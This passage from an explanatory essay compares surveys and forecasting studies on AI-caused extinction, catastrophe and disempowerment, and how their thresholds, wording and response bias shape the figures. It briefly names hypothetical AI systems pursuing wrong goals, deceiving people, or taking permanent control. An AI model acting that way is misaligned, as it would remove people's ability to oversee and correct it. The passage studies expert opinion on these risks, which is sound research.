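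Conversely, the UCL share could be higher than the Expert Survey's median. If 3.4% of researchers were certain that AI would wipe out humanity and everyone else was certain that it wouldn't, the UCL share would be 3.4% and the Expert Survey's median would be zero. You can therefore infer very little about one figure from the other.

Hugo's answer is odd, however, because a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million deaths on average, which is surely worse than a distorted election. He would have written "extinction" if he worried in proportion to expected harm.

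In the 2023 Expert Survey, 54% of respondents called the problem in Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen goals "very important" or "among the most important problems in the field". But Grace and colleagues report that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

Still, the low UCL share gives some support to the suspicion that "5%" can mean little more than "very unlikely". A researcher who took seriously a 1-in-20 chance of everyone dying might be expected to mention it when asked about their greatest worry. But the UCL answers don't distinguish researchers who take the 5% seriously and worry more about more immediate problems from those who wrote 5% without meaning much by it.

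#### A comparison at the high end

The two surveys match reasonably well, given how different their samples were. In the 2023 Expert Survey, about one in twenty respondents to the general version of the direct questions gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 70% chance. Someone who thinks extinction that likely would presumably name it without being prompted. In the UCL survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, and at most 4.4% named either that or disempowerment.

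The surveys also took place about eight months apart. The 2024 Expert Survey may be closer in time, and its results are now out. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Researchers' beliefs about future AI also affect which risks they mention. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team left undefined, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to mention existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%). The five-category question assumes that HLMI will exist, so a researcher who thinks it never will can still give a high answer to that question and have no reason to mention the danger in the UCL survey.

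### The dispute over asking for predictions

O'Donovan and colleagues think that surveys like AI Impacts' use the wrong kind of question. In their view, asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They cite an idea from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They also object that the Expert Survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, and point out that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk.

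The point about uncertainty is right about individuals, since a researcher who settled on 5% after years of thought gives the same answer as one who has no idea and types a small number. The point about diversity is a fairer criticism of the headlines than of the data, because the full range of answers shows that researchers disagree enormously. The percentages can't show whether the same people are more worried about something else, and the open question is better for finding that out.

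But asking for only one concern also hides information. A researcher who worries almost equally about unemployment and extinction may write only "unemployment". Another who is mildly uneasy about privacy and nothing else counts as much as someone in despair. The UCL answers don't show how likely or how bad respondents think their concern is.

The UCL team's conclusions sometimes go beyond this. O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks in AI safety, and recommend that policymakers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Karanam says the answers are valuable as a record of what researchers worry about now, not as predictions. If so, they are not evidence that extinction is unlikely, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing it would need at least a rough estimate of the risk.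 The answers also do not show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, since a person can have more than one concern.

#### AI Impacts' criticism of the UCL method

Grace argued the opposite in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, five months before the UCL paper came out. She wrote that the UCL survey was larger than hers but worse in most other ways that matter. She objected that only 4% of those invited were in the results and that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to survey. She added that the team had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys and didn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

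The 2026 paper answers two of these. It explains where the names came from, and it says the analysis includes only completed surveys from people who ticked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably accounts for the 1,058 missing surveys. The comparison of response rates was also a little unfair, because the Expert Survey's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, and the nearest UCL equivalent is 7.6%.

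The last complaint is valid because O'Donovan and colleagues don't compare respondents with the people who ignored the invitation, though they accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. An unpaid survey from a department that studies science and society might appeal most to researchers who already care about bias, jobs and privacy, but it might also appeal to those who are frightened of AI in general.

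For such a bias to reduce a true share of 10% to the observed 3.4%, researchers who would name existential risk would have to respond at about a third of the rate of everyone else. That is possible, but it is a large difference for an invitation to produce. The finding that only a small minority name existential risk is therefore fairly safe, though the exact share is uncertain.

### The eleven scenarios in the 2023 Expert Survey

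AI Impacts has also asked researchers about their concerns without asking for probabilities. In 2023, 1,345 randomly chosen respondents read eleven short descriptions of things that could go wrong and rated whether each deserved no concern, a little, "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. According to AI Impacts, they did this before the survey had mentioned extinction, even as an example.

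| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals | 71% |

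A sixth scenario also passed 50%, and the other five fell between 30% and 50%. Apart from the five in the table, the scenarios were:

- bias in AI systems making unjust situations worse
- a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe
- people spending less time with other humans
- near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless
- AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions
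- near-full automation making it hard to find meaning in life

Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 did.

The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals are the most similar to the loss of control in the direct questions. On Grace and colleagues' chart, which orders the scenarios from most to least extreme concern, they rank seventh and tenth, and false information ranks first.

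This is better evidence than Hugo that the UCL result and the 5% median are compatible, because it comes from the Expert Survey itself. Nearly everyone who rated the scenarios must also have answered one of the direct questions, since 95% of all respondents did. So a sample of researchers whose median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% also gave answers closer to the UCL result when AI Impacts asked a question more like UCL's. They put false information at the top of a list of concerns and AI with the wrong goals well below it.

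#### Why concern is not a measure of severity

As Grace and colleagues admit, a high rating can reflect likelihood, severity or both. For example, two hypothetical respondents, Irene and Jonas, might both choose "substantial concern" for engineered viruses. Irene thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack that kills a billion people, while Jonas thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack that kills a hundred. Irene's expected death toll is therefore 10 million, and Jonas's is 50.

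The same goes for comparisons between scenarios. Dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers both got 73%, perhaps because respondents thought the first more deadly and the second more likely. False information may have come first because deepfakes already existed. The 86% is the share of respondents who had at least "substantial" concern about false information. It was the largest share for any scenario, but it doesn't measure how strong their concern was.

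Surveys can avoid the problem by asking about likelihood, severity and concern separately, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did in a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The 272 experts also picked the three areas, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

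Weapons and power were also near the top of the experts' ranking by severity, but overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Part of the difference could be due to who did the rating, because experts judged severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the full list. Even so, experts can rank a risk much higher for concern than for severity.

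### Worry and the speed of AI development

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 38% preferred faster progress, 35% preferred slower progress and 27% wanted no change. About 16% wanted AI to advance much faster, while only about 5% wanted it to advance much more slowly.

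These answers come from a survey in which more than half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Some may think the risk is worth taking because AI will cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Others may expect the danger to come long after the five years in the question.

The UCL results are similar. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than the rest to mention existential risk or alignment, but also more likely to say AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These may not be the same people, since only about one in twenty of that group mentioned the risk.

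In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In the UCL survey, 5.4% of answers named the public's poor understanding of AI as a worry and 5.1% named hype, both higher than the share that named existential risk. A researcher can think that the public fears AI for the wrong reasons and still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%.

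## Studies that define severity by deaths or damage

People who answer the Expert Survey must decide for themselves what counts as "extremely bad". Several other research teams set a threshold in advance, usually a number of deaths or a sum of money. One of their projects, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, produced separate forecasts for AI killing a large part of humanity and for AI killing almost everyone. The "1 in X" experiment grew out of this tournament.

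### The tournament's two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons.

Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for decades, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and the people who came closest scored highest. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments too.

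Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but it directly rewards them only for knowing what others think. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that this may only mean they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The institute defined two levels of harm:

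- In an AI-caused catastrophe, more than 10% of humans die within five years.
- In an AI-caused extinction, humanity dies out or its population falls below 5,000.

With about 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths. These definitions classify cases that the Expert Survey leaves open. A war that kills a billion people is a catastrophe but not an extinction. A pandemic that kills 100 million is neither, regardless of how the following centuries turn out.

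| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### How much of the catastrophe probability is survivable

Any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, because the population can't fall from 8 billion to under 5,000 by then without more than a tenth of people dying in some five-year period. Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast therefore gives the probability of a catastrophe without extinction.

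| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 1.75 points | 9 points |
| Share of the catastrophe probability | 82% | 75% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the medians suggest both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

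These shares are only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here are three invented experts whose medians are also 12% and 3%:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Survivable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Luis | 12% | 1% | 92% |
| Mona | 40% | 38% | 5% |

Dividing the medians gives a survivable share of 75%, as it does for the real experts. But Karin and Mona think a catastrophe would almost certainly kill everyone, so the median of the three individual shares is 5%. To find out what the typical participant believed, the institute would have to calculate each person's share before taking the median.

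"Survivable" also has a weaker meaning here than in Ana's table of four futures. If AI killed half of humanity and the survivors never regained control of their future, that would count as a catastrophe without extinction, so the 75% and 82% include some permanent disasters. Neither question would count a permanent AI takeover that didn't kill many people.

Participants' arguments help explain why they thought extinction was so much less likely. Some wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt down the millions who live in remote places. Others described ways AI might kill even those people, such as by cooling the planet to suit its own needs or using up resources that people need to live.

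#### Which danger is greater depends on the threshold

Superforecasters also made forecasts for other dangers by 2100, though those for engineered pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament.

| Superforecasters' medians | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

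They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Which danger they considered greater therefore depended on the severity in question.

#### What changes if advanced AI is certain to arrive

The 5% median from the five-category question is hard to compare with the tournament AI experts' 3% for extinction, because the five-category question is conditional on HLMI existing, while the tournament's main questions were not conditional on HLMI or anything like it.

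In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than in the tournament because not everyone took the later survey. The medians for extinction by 2200 under the same assumption were 3% and 7%.

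#### No help from short-term accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Participants' track records therefore still give no good reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

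### A numerical definition of permanence

The tournament's thresholds measure how many people die but not whether the survivors recover. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to account for both in a follow-up project with 22 people, some concerned about AI and some skeptical. The project defined an "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse that humanity doesn't recover from. A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

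The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad effects over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. This set included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

The groups' answers differed by a factor of more than 150 on the narrow question but by only a third on the wide one. The two questions differed in both the range of outcomes and the time limit, so the results don't show which change reduced the gap. But someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction this century can still expect it to do terrible damage eventually.

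This definition uses a period of a million years, which is close to permanent. It covers permanent poverty and depopulation better than permanent loss of control, because it would exclude a future in which machines rule billions of comfortable people forever.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a new set of questions with death thresholds, which the panel answered in May and June 2026.

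One question used the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. Panel members answered it for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks and so is similar to HLMI.

| Experts' median for an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
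|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the rapid scenario's 10% by 2100 is slightly below the 12% from the tournament's AI experts. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two groups contain different people and the tournament had only about 30 AI experts. The institute's post has no extinction forecast, so it can't be used to update the survivable share.

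The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. This time the institute calculated each person's ratio before taking the median, and found that the typical expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. Dividing one median by the other happens to give the same figure here, but would have given a badly wrong one for Karin, Luis and Mona.

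Respondents gave much higher probabilities when the threshold was much lower. They were asked whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A single plane crash could meet that threshold. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

At this level of severity, superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, so it would be wrong to describe them as generally relaxed about AI. They were less pessimistic than experts in the tournament, but that disagreement was about disasters thousands or millions of times larger.

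Later in 2026, the panel forecast longer lives and fewer deaths from disease if AI progress is rapid, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Unlike the five-category question, a question with a death threshold doesn't let respondents weigh such benefits against the deaths.

#### How much AI adds to an existing danger

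Some disasters could happen without AI, so it matters how much AI adds to their probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates this for epidemics. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching a team of experts at solving problems in laboratory work with viruses.

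These risks sound small partly because they cover a single year. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5% for five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7%, compared with 1.5% over five years at the lower yearly rate. Comparing an annual figure with a figure "by 2100" requires this kind of conversion.

### The Delphi study's five levels of severity

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to collecting severity distributions like Ana's from real experts. Its 272 participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk in their own field, over a five-year horizon. They did this in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

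The research team described each level for ten kinds of harm, of which these are three:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
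| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. The team first set the minimum for the top level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial run showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. It did not extend the level below to cover the gap.

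#### Main results

Participants judged the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organizations take cost-effective precautions. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
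| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do mass harm, for instance by deceiving people or designing weapons, whether through misuse, accident or goals of their own. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five still had at least a 10% chance, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

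#### One level for a costly crime wave and the end of humanity

The top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no upper limit, so it can't separate a survivable catastrophe from extinction. Suppose Ana and Ben had taken part, and everything Ana calls a survivable catastrophe would kill more than a million people. Ana would put 20 points on the top level (12 for survivable catastrophe, 5 for disempowerment and 3 for extinction), and Ben would put 8. Ana would look far more worried, even though Ben gives extinction a higher probability.

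The financial threshold is low for something called catastrophic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from online crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Its experts saw a one-in-four chance that these losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. AI could therefore cause $100 billion in fraud losses over a few years without killing anyone.

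Participants didn't have to say which kind of harm they had in mind. The 12.8% for false information may refer to a global breakdown of truth and trust, which the top level also includes, since it is hard to picture false information killing a million people by 2030. The researchers admit that harms within a level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning oppressive rule that nobody can end, might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. Lock-in could also count as disempowerment, so the top level combines all three of Ana's worst futures.

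A comparison with the institute's panel also suggests that the Delphi percentages aren't mainly about deaths. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi participants gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from one of their 24 risks alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

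If both groups held the same beliefs and counted the same harms, the Delphi figure should have been lower. Perhaps the Delphi participants were more worried, or were thinking of damage to privacy and democracy, which the panel's question leaves out. The Delphi figures are also means, while the panel's are medians.

#### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added

Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would add up to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. The sum counts many events more than once. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon that killed 2 million people, the attack would count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and perhaps under "competitive dynamics" if a company had rushed the system's release.

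The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If 18 independent risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%.

With the real results, the chance of at least one catastrophe should be at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, but it could be almost any higher number. This minimum is approximate because a different group of between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The research team did not assess the joint probability and warns that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

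### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

A survey can also set its threshold by comparison with a familiar disaster. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed.

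The results come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option and were instructed to pick a "weakly" answer even if they had only a slight preference. The 36% includes those who agreed only weakly, and leaves out people who called the question ill-posed or felt too uninformed to answer.

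#### What agreement means

Agreeing that such a catastrophe "could plausibly" happen doesn't commit a respondent to a probability. Two researchers who both put the chance at 2% might answer differently, one agreeing because she can imagine how it would come about and the other disagreeing because 2% seems too low to call plausible. The survey's result would also have been the same whether everyone who agreed had put the chance at 2% or at 60%.

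The 36% is a share of respondents, like the Expert Survey's threshold shares, but its threshold is unknown. About a third of respondents were unwilling to dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe, but they did not necessarily expect one, and the other 64% did not necessarily think one impossible.

The severity is also open to interpretation, because people disagree about what an all-out nuclear war would do. Respondents who think it would kill everyone have to judge whether AI could cause extinction, while those who think it would kill several hundred million people only have to judge whether AI could cause that much harm. The statement puts no upper limit on the harm, so agreement could refer to extinction or to a smaller catastrophe.

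Some respondents also complained about the wording, saying they would have agreed with something less extreme than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% were seriously concerned about negative effects of AI, which is reasonable, though the people beyond that 36% were worried about smaller harms. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose how to train and use them. Taken literally, the statement also excludes a case where a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, because the terrorist makes the decision to kill.

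#### A puzzle when set beside the Expert Survey

In the same year, the median answer to the general version of the direct questions was 5%, so at least half of those respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 5% or more. That share is larger than the 36% of NLP researchers who called a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war plausible, even though most people would presumably consider extinction or disempowerment at least that bad.

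The two groups may differ because they work in different parts of AI. The NLP statement is also narrower, since it covers only this century and only decisions by AI. But many people who write "5%" could also be people who would not call the outcome plausible. That would fit the suspicion that some respondents use 5% to mean "very unlikely", although comparing different groups provides only weak evidence for it.

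### The definitions compared

In this table, "separate" means that respondents gave a probability for extinction by itself.

| Study | Outcome | Threshold | Horizon | Respondents | Extinction separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, five-category question | "Extremely bad" overall impact of HLMI | None; extinction is an example | "Long run" | 2,704 machine learning researchers (2023) | No |
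| Expert Survey, direct questions | Extinction or disempowerment | As permanent and severe as extinction | None, or 100 years | 2,637 machine learning researchers (2023) | No |
| Tournament, catastrophe | Mass death caused by AI | Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 30 AI experts | Yes, in the next row |
| Tournament, extinction | Extinction caused by AI | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts | Yes |
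| Tournament follow-up | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 22 concerned and skeptical participants | No |
| Expert panel, catastrophe | AI-related mass death | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | AI experts and superforecasters | No |
| Expert panel, harm event | Deaths or damage caused by AI | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | No |
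| Biosecurity study | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | One year | 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 22 superforecasters | No |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or comparable social harm | 2030 | 272 AI risk experts | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI decisions | As bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 327 NLP researchers | No |

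Suppose that in 2029 terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 10 million people before the world recovers. The event would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study, as a harm event for the expert panel, and as an epidemic in the biosecurity study. It would fall far short of both tournament thresholds and would not count on the direct questions. On the five-category question, respondents would have to judge for themselves which category it belonged in.

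If AI systems took permanent control in 2029 without killing anyone, the tournament, its follow-up and the biosecurity study would not capture it. The direct questions would cover it if the respondent thought it was as severe as extinction. The Delphi study would probably classify it as authoritarian lock-in, at the same severity level as $100 billion of fraud.

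## Whether the respondents represent the field

However well a question is worded, the results reflect only the opinions of the people who answer it. In 2023, AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, of whom 2,778 responded and about 15,700 did not. If the non-respondents were less worried about AI than the respondents, the published figures are too high.

### The criticisms

Scientific American collected the main criticisms of the survey soon after the 2023 results came out. The criticisms concern how the survey framed its questions, who ran and funded it, and which researchers it invited.

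Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

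Both objections are about wording, so they would apply even if everyone had responded. Dietterich's point about HLMI affects the five-category question but not the direct questions, which don't require that assumption and still had medians of 5% or 10%. Van Erven is right that a vague question lets each respondent imagine something different. But naming a cause might not lower the answers, since the question that mentions losing control of AI had the highest median of the three direct questions.

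Open Philanthropy, a foundation that promotes effective altruism, paid for the 2023 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members see AI as a threat to human survival. Grace told Scientific American that she has written about the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the survey's funding went to respondents, and she thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

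That is a good reply to the charge of deliberate distortion. Funders who worry about extinction may still be more willing to pay for surveys about it, but this affects the choice of questions more than the researchers' answers.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving out FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish only at those conferences had no chance to respond. They might put more emphasis on present harms, but nobody knows what probability they would give to extinction.

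### Who dropped out and who never started

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, though that doesn't make the sample representative. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes another survey of researchers who published at leading venues in 2022. The survey's invitation revealed only that the subject had to do with AI, and 6.2% of recipients ended up in the sample.

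Working back from AI Impacts' figures gives a rough picture of what happened to the 2023 invitations:

| What people did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at a question | 15,190 | 82% |
| Looked, but answered nothing | 490 | 3% |
| Answered something, but left before the end | 140 | 1% |
| Reached the end | 2,640 | 14% |

Given these numbers, the 5% median can't be the result of unconcerned people starting the survey, seeing the questions about extinction and leaving. Grace works through the worst case in the FAQ. If the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the direct question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. This argument applies only to the 2023 survey, because far more people dropped out in 2022.

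The 490 people who looked at the survey and left could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction. They are too few to change the results much. The main uncertainty is how the 15,190 people who never saw a question would have answered.

### Could skeptics have stayed away?

The invitation didn't mention risk, but some people could have recognized the organizations behind the survey. In 2022, Grace tried different logos on the invitations, including the University of Oxford's and that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about AI. All the combinations got response rates of 8% to 9%, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Similar rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded, because a logo that attracted ten worried researchers and deterred ten skeptical ones could leave the rate about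 the same.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't respond a link for explaining why, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down.

Müller and Bostrom had a similar experience with their earlier survey, as they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). One invited researcher refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by email and got three answers. All three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group, whereas one would expect later dates if skeptics had stayed away. But three answers prove very little, and they concerned the timing of HLMI rather than its harm.

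A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that opinions might explain something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts that the share is so high. Its possible effect on the "extremely bad" question is easy to estimate:

1. Ten percent of the 15,681 non-respondents is about 1,570 people. Suppose all of them would have given "extremely bad" outcomes less than 5%.
2. Suppose everyone else would have answered as the respondents did, with 57.8% giving at least 5%. That makes about 9,760 people.
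3. Those 9,760 are 53% of all 18,459, so the median would still be 5%.

The median would fall below 5% if such skeptics made up about 16% of non-respondents. That is plausible, so the exact figure of 5% is less certain than the large sample suggests. But the new median might still be 3% or 4%. It would reach zero only if people who answered 0% had responded at no more than slightly over half the rate of everyone else.

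#### Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject

The opposite worry is that people who fear AI were especially likely to take part. The evidence on this is better. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group presumably includes most respondents who work on AI safety. Among those who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", the median on the direct questions was still 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because of it.

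Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't produce the 5% median, but they could have raised the mean. For example, if the 10.3% averaged 50% on the general version, the mean without them would be about 12% instead of 16.2%. We also can't tell how many skeptics ignored the invitation from the result for people who had thought little about the subject.

Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the extra money brought in reluctant researchers and they answered like everyone else, non-response bias would be a smaller concern.

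### Gender, region and seniority

To see who was missing in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Four groups stood out:

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% | Same median as academics on the direct questions (5%) |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
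| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Hardly at all on "extremely bad" outcomes |
| People in Asia | 84% | Higher median on the direct questions among those who took their first degree in Asia (10%) |

In the abstract of the journal version, Grace and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates, but the rates in the first three rows differ more than that suggests. Unequal rates distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women were about a tenth of both samples. If their mean answer was 5 points lower than men's, giving them their full weight would lower the overall mean by only about 0.2 points. Giving people in Asia their full weight would probably raise the estimates.

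This method can detect bias only in publicly visible traits, such as job, country and number of citations. Two researchers can match on all of these and still differ in how worried they are about AI.

Mitchell suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email. She had ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Highly cited researchers did respond less often, but a table from AI Impacts suggests that this made little difference:

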